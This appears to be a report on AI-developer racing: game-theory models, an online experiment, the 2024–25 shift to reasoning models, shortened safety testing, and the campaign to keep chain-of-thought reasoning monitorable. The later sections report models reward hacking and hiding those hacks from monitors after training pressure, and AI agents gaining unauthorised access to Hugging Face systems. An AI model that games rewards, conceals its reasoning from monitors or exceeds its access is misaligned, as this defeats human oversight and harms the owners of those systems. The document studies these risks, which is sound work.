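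In the worked example, a company that cheats openly gets a payoff of 0.345, less than the 0.400 it gets from pacing. If its rival takes one period to detect the cheating, its payoff rises to 0.410. Cheating breaks even with pacing at a delay of about 0.61 periods, and joint pacing collapses if detection takes longer. Pacing fails at any delay if the hazard rate is below 0.5, and can hold at any delay if the rate is 1 or above. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from letting outside evaluators track their internal progress, because this would shorten the detection delay.

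Two months earlier, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied a related problem in *Racing to Ruin*. In their model, a company that stops can never restart, and the danger comes from developing AI, not from having it. Both companies may race until disaster strikes if they are slow to notice that a rival has stopped, or if each thinks the other is likely to be a fanatic who will never stop. With very little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

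Faster detection doesn't always help, though, because it also means a company loses less by letting its rival stop first. At moderate levels of trust, a modest improvement in transparency can tempt both companies to wait for each other, which destroys an equilibrium in which both would have stopped immediately. Stopping immediately becomes stable again only if detection gets faster still.

Both papers leave out things that could matter in practice. They model only two companies, both of which know how dangerous each step is. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, neither company can speed up safety work by spending more on it. The companies also care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. If they cared about the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain.

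### How much time does racing cost?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models these forces in a numerical scenario. The scenario runs from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose what share of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys the value of all three. Half of the industry's value at the end is a prize for commercial leadership, and a developer that reaches the end earlier has a better chance of winning it.

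Racing developers get through this period in 18 months. They take 69 months under a common rule that sets the same research share for all of them, chosen to maximise their combined payoff.

| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers race, but arriving early doesn't help them win | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
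| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Gan assumed the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe, taking both from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers would put half of their compute into capability research, then made the contest for the prize strong enough to produce that choice. The 69 months is a result of the model, but it depends on all these assumptions, so the two numbers don't measure how much racing speeds up real companies.

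The model is more useful for showing why developers race. Each one slows down only if waiting another month would reduce the hazard by enough. For a racing developer, the required reduction (V) is:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ measures how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three developers, κ at 7.5% and π at one half, the sum is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, compared with 0.25% under the common rule. Of the 0.75%, 0.25% is normal discounting and 0.5% arises because a developer counts only a third of the hazard it creates for the industry. The remaining 7.5% comes from the contest.

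The share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on which change Gan makes first. If Gan removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes developers count all the hazard they create, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only 39% of the original gap. The order matters because the contest and the uncounted hazard multiply each other's effects. A developer that ignores two thirds of the harm from its own speed gives everything it gains from speed, including its chance of the prize, three times as much weight relative to that harm.

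Averaged over the two orders, the contest's share is 65%. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, the share is 69% if the contest is removed first, 20% if it is removed second, and 44% on average. The model can't reproduce the assumed behavior if the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, or if the full-speed period lasts less than about 13 months. Developers in the model choose one research share at the start and keep to it, so they can't react to a rival's breakthrough.

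The three developers start level, but Gan's formula for the contest can be used to calculate the effect of a gap. Between two level developers, a month's head start raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51.9%. For a developer already two years ahead, another month raises it from 85.8% to 86.7%. The month adds about twice as much to the chance of winning when the developers are level, which fits the patent-race result that efforts rise as the gap narrows.

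Developers also race harder when there are more of them. With two developers instead of three, the research share falls to 11% and the chance of catastrophe to 53%. With four or five, developers put everything they can into research and take 14.6 months, with an 81% chance of catastrophe. Restraint by one developer helps only a little. If one of the three drops to the common-rule share, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

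In Gan's model, if every developer immediately published all its capability findings, they would slow down to the pace of the common rule even without the rule. Nobody could get ahead by working faster, because everyone else would have the same findings. Each developer's research would also move the whole industry forward, so a developer deciding whether to speed up would face the same balance of risk and reward as the industry. But this requires complete and immediate publication. A company that publishes six months late keeps a six-month head start, and one that holds back its best ideas has its own reason to race. Foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, could also use the published findings.

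### What people do in an experimental race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether people behave as these models predict. They paired up people online and asked them to play rival technology companies. In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step, while Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and earned a larger immediate reward. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that it had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100 points, or half of it in a tie.

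A player who won or tied could still suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of the player's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk, which the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90% for different groups. They recruited 471 people and included 338 in the main analysis.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered their prediction that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also predicted that people's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would predict how they played. The results supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. The researchers added the 10% group later, and its players chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

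The failure is striking because *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) predicted that safe development would win out at high risk. In its theoretical model, when a large prize is close and unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, this happens once the risk of a setback passes about 78%. Between 33% and 78%, everyone would be better off developing safely, but unsafe development spreads anyway. The experiment's prize was much smaller than the model's, so those exact thresholds may not apply. Still, participants often chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 90%, which suggests that a high maximum risk was a weak deterrent.

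The rules of the game may explain part of this. If two players always choose Safe for nine rounds, they tie and earn 59 points each. If one player instead chooses Unsafe once, that player wins by half a step. With a maximum risk of 60%, that one choice carries less than a 7% chance of a setback, and the player can expect about 103 points. With a maximum of 90%, the expected score is still about 99 points. In a race this close, one Unsafe choice is enough to win the whole prize, so raising the maximum risk hardly reduces the temptation to make it.

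After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players copied their opponents. In the most detailed analysis, a player who had just chosen Safe, and was in an average position in the race, had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). A link this strong would be very unlikely to appear by chance. But in the preregistered version of the analysis, the link was weaker and narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

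The evidence on falling behind is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed analysis, when both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third (coefficient −0.296 for each step ahead, p = 0.048). The effect was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first move (−0.238, p = 0.113). In simpler analyses, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but not significantly. They may have been ahead because they chose Unsafe often, which would hide any tendency to take risks when behind.

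All these patterns are exploratory, so they are better treated as ideas for a new experiment than as confirmed results. The experiment can't show that a closer contest causes people to take more risks, because the researchers didn't assign players to close or distant races. It also can't show that competition itself does, because every player had a rival. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas a real AI disaster could hurt everyone.

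### Evidence from scientists

Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein's *Race to the Bottom* (2025) presents evidence of rushing among structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. These scientists get much more credit for publishing a structure first, and they deposit their results in a public database that includes objective measures of quality. Hill and Stein could therefore compare the care taken by many teams doing similar work, which is hard to do in AI.

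Structures that looked more important in advance attracted more competition, and scientists finished them faster but did lower-quality work. Important structures might also be harder to get right, so Hill and Stein looked at scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to publish first. The pattern was weaker among them, which suggests that the race for credit caused at least some of the drop in quality.

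This is better evidence than the experiment for the claim that competition makes skilled people less careful. But it concerns how many teams compete for a result and how much that result is worth, not what happens when the gap between two known rivals narrows, as it might in a transition. A poor protein structure is also much less dangerous to the biologists who produce it than an AI catastrophe would be to AI developers, so the biologists had little reason to want a joint slowdown.

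### What a transition might change

None of these models includes a paradigm transition, so applying them to one means guessing which of their quantities would change and by how much. The guesses in the table are inferences.

| Possible change | Why a transition might cause it | Effect in the models |
|---|---|---|
| The lead shrinks | Experience with the old method counts for less | Companies work harder and take less care if only winning matters, but a leader is more willing to slow down if its rival will too |
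| More developers have a chance of winning | Early versions of the new method are cheap | In Gan's scenario, a fourth developer raises the research share from 50% to 95% |
| A head start becomes more valuable | A small lead in the new method could grow quickly | Doubling the value of a month's head start also raises the share to 95% |
| Safety research becomes less productive | Researchers have to build new tools | A 25% drop in its productivity has the same effect, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 89% |
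| Capability gets further ahead of safety | Old monitoring methods stop working | Fudenberg and Koh's companies may no longer find a pause worthwhile |
| Rivals are harder to observe | The new method hasn't yet appeared in a product | Secret racing becomes more profitable |
| A large prize seems closer | Progress speeds up | Unsafe development does better in the model by Han and colleagues |

Most of these changes would make racing worse. Only a smaller lead could also reduce it, and the other changes could cancel that benefit. A leader will slow down for a close rival only if it can see the rival holding back in return. If neither company can tell how far the other has got with a new method, they may be nearly level without knowing it.

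A transition might also widen the lead, because the first developer to get a new method working could pull away from the others, just as the first company to make the preliminary discovery can drive its rival out of a patent race. The contest might then be closest before anyone has mastered the method, when developers know least about it, and less close once one succeeds. How long each phase lasts would depend on how quickly others could copy the leader.

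Developers may also disagree about how dangerous a new method is, a possibility these models leave out. In Fudenberg and Koh's worked example, a company that puts the hazard rate at 0.9 would rather pace than race, as long as its rival does the same. A company that puts it at 0.3 would rather race whatever its rival does. If these two companies competed, the less cautious one would race, and the other's best response would be to race too, even if its estimate of the danger were correct.

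## What happened when reasoning models arrived?

The models of racing don't show how real companies behave when their main method changes. The best-documented case is the arrival of reasoning models, between September 2024 and the end of 2025. Rivals caught up with OpenAI within months, and some developers raised their spending on the new training stage tenfold in a single step. Newspapers also reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing to days, but most of that reduction seems to have come before the first reasoning model, so the transition probably didn't start it.

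### From o1-preview to general use

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. OpenAI (2024) reported that the new kind of model solved 83% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematics Olympiad, compared with 13% for GPT-4o. The company hid the model's full reasoning, so rivals had to work out the method themselves.

| Date | Developer | Model | Time since o1-preview |
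|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 69 days |
| 27 November 2024 | Alibaba | QwQ | 76 days |
| 19 December 2024 | Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 98 days |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek | R1 | 4 months |
| February 2025 | xAI, Anthropic | Grok 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5 months |

DeepSeek said its preview matched o1-preview on two sets of mathematics problems. In *QwQ* (2024), the programmer Simon Willison wrote that OpenAI's work had clearly inspired Alibaba's model. Google built its version on a midrange model from earlier the same month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google debuts reasoning-optimized Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental model* (2024).

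R1 had a much bigger effect than these early versions because DeepSeek let anyone download the model and explained its training. Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek-R1 triggers boom in reasoning-enabled language models*, Meta reportedly set up special teams to study and imitate R1. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), the AI researcher Huan Sun suggested that R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models. By the end of 2025, most new language models reasoned without being prompted to, according to *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems*.

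Two to four months is a short lag. Amodei estimated that DeepSeek's pretrained model V3, released a month before R1, was close to American models seven to ten months older. DeepSeek was therefore much nearer the front in reasoning training than in pretraining. This fits the idea from research on patent races that a new preliminary discovery can bring a laggard back into the contest.

The lags measure the time between public releases, though, so they don't show how long anyone took to develop a model. OpenAI had reportedly been working on reasoning since 2023. Its rivals may have copied in months what took OpenAI a year or more, or they may have been working on similar ideas before September.

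### Why several companies could compete

Amodei's "crossover point" would explain why others followed so quickly, since many companies can afford a method that still yields large gains for a million dollars. But Amodei added that a company needs a strong pretrained model to start from and can compete this cheaply only until the leaders raise their spending.

DeepSeek's figures support the claim about cost. Training R1 took 512 chips and cost $294,000, according to heise online's *Deepseek-R1*, which cites the company's article in *Nature*. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the chip time as 147,000 hours, which implies a price of $2 an hour. At that price, the 2.8 million hours spent pretraining V3 cost about $5.6 million, so training R1 added only about 5%. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* had estimated a higher cost for R1, about $1 million,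 or 20% of the pretraining cost.

Neither sum includes failed experiments, salaries or the purchase of chips. Amodei valued DeepSeek's reported stock of chips at about $1 billion, and R1 added little to the company's total costs.

But a company didn't have to pretrain the model itself. Nvidia built the reasoning model Llama-Nemotron Ultra from a Llama model that Meta had released publicly. Its reinforcement learning used less than 1% as much compute as Meta's pretraining, and its test scores were comparable to R1's and o1's. A strong pretrained model was necessary, but it didn't guarantee that a company would be near the frontier. Meta had the same Llama model, far more money than DeepSeek and, reportedly, teams assigned to the problem, yet almost a year after o1-preview, Epoch AI could find no clear reasoning model in the Llama family.

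Nvidia also had help that OpenAI hadn't. Before the reinforcement learning, it trained its model on worked solutions, many of them written by other reasoning models, including R1. Microsoft did the same for Phi-4-reasoning with solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini, and then needed less than 0.01% of its pretraining compute for the reinforcement learning. OpenAI researchers reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's outputs too. DeepSeek told the referees of its *Nature* article that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples.

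### How quickly spending rose

The period when reasoning training used relatively little compute was short at the biggest companies. OpenAI said it had used ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1. Epoch AI thinks this figure almost certainly refers to compute for reasoning training, and says the two models were four months apart. It calculated that if compute for reasoning training kept growing at that rate, it would match the compute used in the largest training runs of any kind within about a year. Growth would then have to slow to about fourfold a year, the rate for training compute as a whole.

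xAI reported reaching that point sooner. In July 2025, ten months after o1-preview, its *Grok 4* (2025) announced reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips, about 390 times as many as DeepSeek had used for R1. According to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, xAI used ten times as much compute for this stage as it had for Grok 3 less than five months earlier.

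OpenAI appears to have relied on the new stage for most of its progress. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and 18 months of gains came from later training alone. This is an outside account, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI may have built o3 on the newer GPT-4.1.

Experiments also came to require a lot of compute. By 2026, a single test of how reinforcement learning scales could take 10,000 to 100,000 hours of chip time, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The upper figure is about two thirds of the chip time DeepSeek used to train R1.

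### Who stayed close

Amodei predicted that good reasoning models would soon be out of reach for most companies. DeepSeek's next major report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), partly supports this. It describes a widening gap between open models and the best closed ones from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and attributes this partly to open developers spending too little on the stages after pretraining. DeepSeek's budget for those stages had risen to more than 10% of its pretraining cost, roughly double the share for R1, while xAI had multiplied its spending by ten in less than half the time between R1 and V3.2.

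But DeepSeek stayed competitive. V3.2 performed about as well as GPT-5 on several reasoning tests, four months after GPT-5 came out. R1 had also arrived four months after o1-preview, so by this rough measure the lag hadn't grown. A version of V3.2 that reasons at greater length matched Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was only weeks old. The widening gap that DeepSeek describes is in complex tasks, especially those where a model acts as an agent, using tools over many steps. A company with a modest budget could still compete on problems with checkable answers, where the new method was first used.

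*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. It puts spending by two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), at only $141 million and $216 million over periods of about a year.

Figures from three companies give little support to a natural explanation, that followers skip the failed experiments. If they did, they should spend a larger share of their compute on the final training of models they release. MiniMax's share was 23%, compared with 10% for OpenAI, but Z.ai's was only 12%, and MiniMax's falls to as little as 12% without its video models. Three companies are too few to settle the matter.

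Rivals may also have been able to catch up because the leaders' extra spending was bringing smaller gains. According to Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a developer typically has to raise reinforcement-learning compute 10,000-fold to match the improvement from letting a model reason 100 times as long. Developers could afford increases of that size only because their spending started so low. Ord expects most further gains to come from longer reasoning, which costs money every time somebody uses the model.

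Ord suggested that this could leave more room for small companies, since a large one gains less from spreading a huge training bill over many customers. Epoch AI was doubtful, because earlier techniques that traded training compute for running costs hadn't changed the business much.

### Did rivals make developers hurry?

Fast-growing budgets are weak evidence of racing, since a developer with no competitors would also spend more on a method that worked this well. Better evidence would be a company changing its plans because of what a rival had done.

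A week after R1 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". This is one fairly direct example of the conduct that the racing claim predicts, and it comes from the person who decides on releases. It is less clear whether OpenAI did bring releases forward. The company released o3-mini on 31 January, but Altman had said on 17 January, before R1 came out, that it would be ready in a couple of weeks.

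Amodei drew a different lesson from DeepSeek's success. He told the newsletter ChinaTalk that if the United States and China stayed roughly even, almost nothing would stop either from pushing ahead, given the economic and military value at stake. He wanted stricter controls on chip exports, which would widen the American lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a close rival makes restraint easier only if each side expects the other to slow down too, and Amodei plainly didn't expect that.

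### Shorter tests and late documents

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety-testing its models from months to days, as summarised in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One current tester said the company should be getting more cautious, not less.

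OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. When another reporter asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated safety framework.

Automation is a reasonable but partial answer. A computer can run in an afternoon tests that once took people weeks, and a reasoning model built on a familiar pretrained model may need fewer checks than an entirely new one. But some dangers turn up only after people have spent a long time with a model. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities two months in. The pace of releases makes such long tests difficult. Because o3 followed o1 by only four months, a six-month test of o1 would still have been running when o3 came out.

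The updated framework appeared a few days after the newspaper story. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI also wrote in the new framework that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. Even so, the clause makes OpenAI's safeguards depend partly on its least careful competitor. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment did something similar when they copied an opponent's unsafe choice.

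Several developers also released models before the documents describing their risks and tests, often called model cards or system cards.

- DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview had no model card when it came out in November 2024, as Maginative's *Chinese AI lab DeepSeek challenges OpenAI with new reasoning model* noted.
- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and its model card about three weeks later. Google told the news site TechCrunch that it considered the first release experimental.
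- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model.
- xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, and published one the following month.

A late document means that people were using the model before outsiders could check the company's tests, though it doesn't prove that the company skipped them.

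However, by OpenAI's account, the transition began with more outside testing and a safety improvement. OpenAI gave the American and British government AI safety institutes early access to a research version of o1 under recently signed agreements. It also reported that o1-preview was much better than GPT-4o at keeping to its rules when users tried to trick it, scoring 84 out of 100 on one of the company's hardest tests, compared with 22 for GPT-4o.

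### The pressure before 2024

Companies were rushing to release AI long before reasoning models arrived. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks Google's management declared a "code red", *The New York Times* reported. The newspaper later saw a Google presentation that proposed to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept when releasing AI, and to create a faster route through its internal reviews. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023.

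ChatGPT's popularity was enough to make Google less cautious, even though ChatGPT didn't introduce a new main method. OpenAI had adapted an existing pretrained model for conversation, and Google had similar models that it had chosen not to release.

OpenAI faced similar pressure. Jan Leike, who had led its work on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend), resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* connected his departure with the later reports of shortened tests. In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed GPT-4o's safety testing into one week to meet a May launch date. The company said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

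| Model | Release | Reported time for safety testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Six months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | One week |
| OpenAI's newest models | Spring 2025 | Days, sometimes less than a week |

If these figures are roughly comparable, nearly all of the fall came between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, before the public had seen a reasoning model. They may not be, since they come from different people who may have counted different tests. Even so, the transition to reasoning models does not account for the whole drop from six months to a few days.

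Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, already said the company might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. OpenAI's 2025 clause applies much more easily, because it requires only that somebody release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

A transition begins inside a company before anyone outside hears of it. OpenAI was reportedly already working on reasoning when Leike resigned and when it tested GPT-4o, and excitement about the new method could have added to the hurry. But GPT-4o wasn't a reasoning model, and competition with Google is a simpler explanation for its launch, since OpenAI presented it the day before Google's annual developer conference.

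### Separating the transition from other causes

There is a good case that the transition brought rivals closer together. DeepSeek's lag fell from between seven and ten months to about four, and the low cost of the new stage explains how. According to most of the race models, each company should feel more pressure when more of them are within reach of the lead. Altman's promise to bring releases forward suggests that OpenAI felt some of that pressure.

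It is much harder to say that the transition made companies less careful, because funding was growing throughout and American policy changed. On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, President Trump revoked an order that had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. A company that published less about safety that spring might have been responding to DeepSeek, to the policy change or to its investors.

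In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, without a system card. Two days later it released o3, which is, with one. This is weak evidence that the new method didn't make OpenAI careless about documentation, since o3 would then have been the more likely of the two to lack a card. OpenAI seems to have based the decision on how capable each model was. The comparison involves only two models and doesn't show how long OpenAI tested either of them.

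A better test would compare companies that adopted reasoning models at different times. Meta was about a year behind OpenAI but faced the same investors and the same government. If Meta shortened its safety testing just as much over that year, reasoning models probably weren't the cause. If it shortened its testing only after it began work on a reasoning model, the racing claim would look much stronger. Neither company routinely publishes how long it tests each model.

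## Could safety researchers keep AI reasoning readable?

The effort to keep models' reasoning readable is the best test so far of the claim that paradigm transitions offer a chance to steer research. The method was new, researchers at rival companies agreed on what they wanted, and they argued for it within a year of the first reasoning model. Developers later adopted much of what they proposed.

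But reasoning was readable before anyone campaigned for it, and most of the proposals required little of developers. In September 2026 OpenAI released a model whose reasoning was substantially harder to monitor and that reportedly used a technique the researchers had warned about. The campaign seems to have done more to make this decline visible than to prevent it.

### Why the reasoning was readable

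In an ordinary transformer, each token passes through a fixed stack of layers in order. Later layers can use the results of earlier ones, but not the reverse. If a problem is hard enough to need more sequential steps than the stack allows, the model has to write intermediate results as tokens, which then enter at the first layer with the rest of the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes this intermediate text as a form of working memory.

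People can understand the text because pretraining on human writing leaves models with a strong tendency to use words as people do, though a model could in principle use English words to mean something else. The reinforcement learning of 2024 didn't remove this tendency. Developers graded only the final answer, so models had little to gain from making their reasoning look good. Some wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test.

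Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model needing to reason in text and merely tending to. On easier problems, a model may write out its reasoning even when it could answer without doing so. A monitor can still catch misbehavior in such cases, but the model could stop writing out its reasoning. Monitoring is more dependable when the dangerous task is too hard for the model to do without reasoning in text.

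Developers adopted long chains of thought because they made models much more capable. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, dates the first convincing results to mid-2023. He says OpenAI has worked to preserve and use chain-of-thought monitoring since its first reasoning models, so some people there saw the safety benefit early, though the company would have wanted the method without it.

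### What the researchers asked for

Korbak and colleagues published their paper in July 2025, ten months after o1-preview. Its authors included Pachocki and other staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, writing in a personal capacity. Ilya Sutskever and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton endorsed it.

The paper named several ways developers could lose readable reasoning. Much more reinforcement learning might make the reasoning text drift from ordinary English. Developers might grade the text directly, for instance to make it shorter or more polite, and so teach models to write reasoning that looks right. Grading only the answers could have a similar but weaker effect, since the same network produces both the answers and the reasoning. A new architecture might also let models reason at length internally.

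Korbak and colleagues asked developers to do three things:

- develop good tests of monitorability;
- publish the results in system cards;
- take the results into account when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it.

A developer, for example, might weigh up whether to adopt an architecture with unreadable reasoning and then record its decision in the system card. Korbak and colleagues thought a firm commitment to preserve chains of thought in their current form might block better safety methods, such as rewarding a model for reasoning well, so they didn't ask anyone to rule out an architecture of this kind.

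### What developers adopted, and what it cost them

OpenAI already had a practice of not grading chains of thought directly, but it discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some models during reinforcement learning. It investigated and concluded that the effect on monitorability was unlikely to be substantial. An outside reviewer wrote in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

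Whether developers put direct training pressure on a model's reasoning text appears to matter, judging by a small training run at Google. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the safety card for Gemini 4. At the start of the run, which applied this pressure, the model failed to mention 11.2% of its reward hacks, cases where it earned the reward without properly doing the task. By the end, it failed to mention 36.4%. In a comparable run without the pressure, the amount the model wrote about hacking stayed roughly constant.

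OpenAI probably gave up little by following this norm. Grading only answers is simpler than grading every step, and readable reasoning helps a developer find faults in its own training. The main drawback is that the developer can't polish the reasoning for customers, but OpenAI was hiding most of it from them anyway.

In December 2025 the company published *Monitoring Monitorability*, which introduced 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. In each one, a second model, the monitor, reads the first model's output and tries to detect something about its behavior. The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. Monitors that could read the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only actions and answers, and longer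 reasoning was easier to monitor.

That last result means a developer can improve oversight by having a model reason for longer, though the model then costs more to run. The tests are cheap by comparison, and OpenAI released most of its datasets in April 2026 (Guan, Wang et al., 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). The bigger drawback of testing is having to publish bad results, which OpenAI later did.

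In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, turned the researchers' requests into recommendations. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) recommends that developers publish monitorability tests and treat monitorability as a key safety feature. It adds that, "all else equal", they should avoid training chains of thought to "look nice" and should prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning until other ways of inspecting models work equally well.

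The preference about architecture was the strongest of these recommendations and went further than the 2025 paper, which had only asked developers to consider the matter. But following it in January required almost no change, because the standard architectures already needed chains of thought. The Forum also wrote that other considerations might override several of its recommendations. A developer could therefore support the norm without giving anything up until a better-performing alternative came along.

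### How recurrent depth works

The alternative was recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer. Raschka explains it using Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that anyone can download.

1. The model converts each token of the input into a list of numbers.
2. The numbers pass through 22 blocks of layers, each of which transforms them using its own weights, the numbers that the model learned in training.
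3. An ordinary transformer would now predict the next token. Nanbeige instead sends the results back to the first block and through all 22 again, using the same weights.
4. After the second pass, the model predicts a token, adds it to the text, and starts again.

Each token therefore goes through 44 rounds of processing, but the model stores only 22 blocks. This saves memory but not computation, since running 22 blocks twice takes about as much work as running 44 different blocks once.

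Some models repeat only part of the stack. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, give the general formula for effective depth:

Effective depth = fixed layers + (number of loops × looped layers)

| Model | Fixed layers | Looped layers | Loops | Effective depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 0 | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 0 | 48 | 4 | 192 |
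| Huginn-0125 | 4 | 4 | 32 | 132 |

Greater depth lets a model do more computation between written tokens. Suppose a problem takes 10,000 sequential steps. A model that can do 100 steps per token has to write at least 100 tokens, while one that can do 200 has to write at least 50. The written reasoning then records only every hundredth or two-hundredth step. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) shows in theory that more loops can replace written steps without limiting what the model can compute. It also notes that a model may find this hard to learn from pretraining alone, because predicting the next token doesn't directly teach it the steps in between.

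A model with twice the depth needs to write less text, but it still needs to write some. A more radical design would pass the model's internal numbers from one token to the next, so that a long line of thought would not have to be written out. Researchers call such unreadable reasoning "neuralese". Raschka describes an August 2026 experiment with such a design, the full-bandwidth transformer. The design shortened a small model's written reasoning on mathematics problems, but the effect disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions.

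A developer may not lose much by forgoing loops. In a September 2026 study that Raschka summarises, models that ran the middle half of their blocks twice needed about 6.8% to 18% less training compute to match ordinary models with similar running costs. If efficiency improves about sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, that saving equals roughly two to six weeks of progress. The gain could be larger at a frontier developer, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how large it was for Astra.

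### The dispute over Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved OpenAI's forthcoming model but would make it reveal less of its "thinking". An anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development said the technique was recurrent depth.

The news came after OpenAI's AI agents had gained unauthorised access that summer to computer systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that many people thought closer monitoring of the agents' reasoning would have let OpenAI stop them much sooner. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who co-wrote the 2025 paper, wrote that the report, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". *Red Alert* (Marcus, 2026) called it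 a safety red line.

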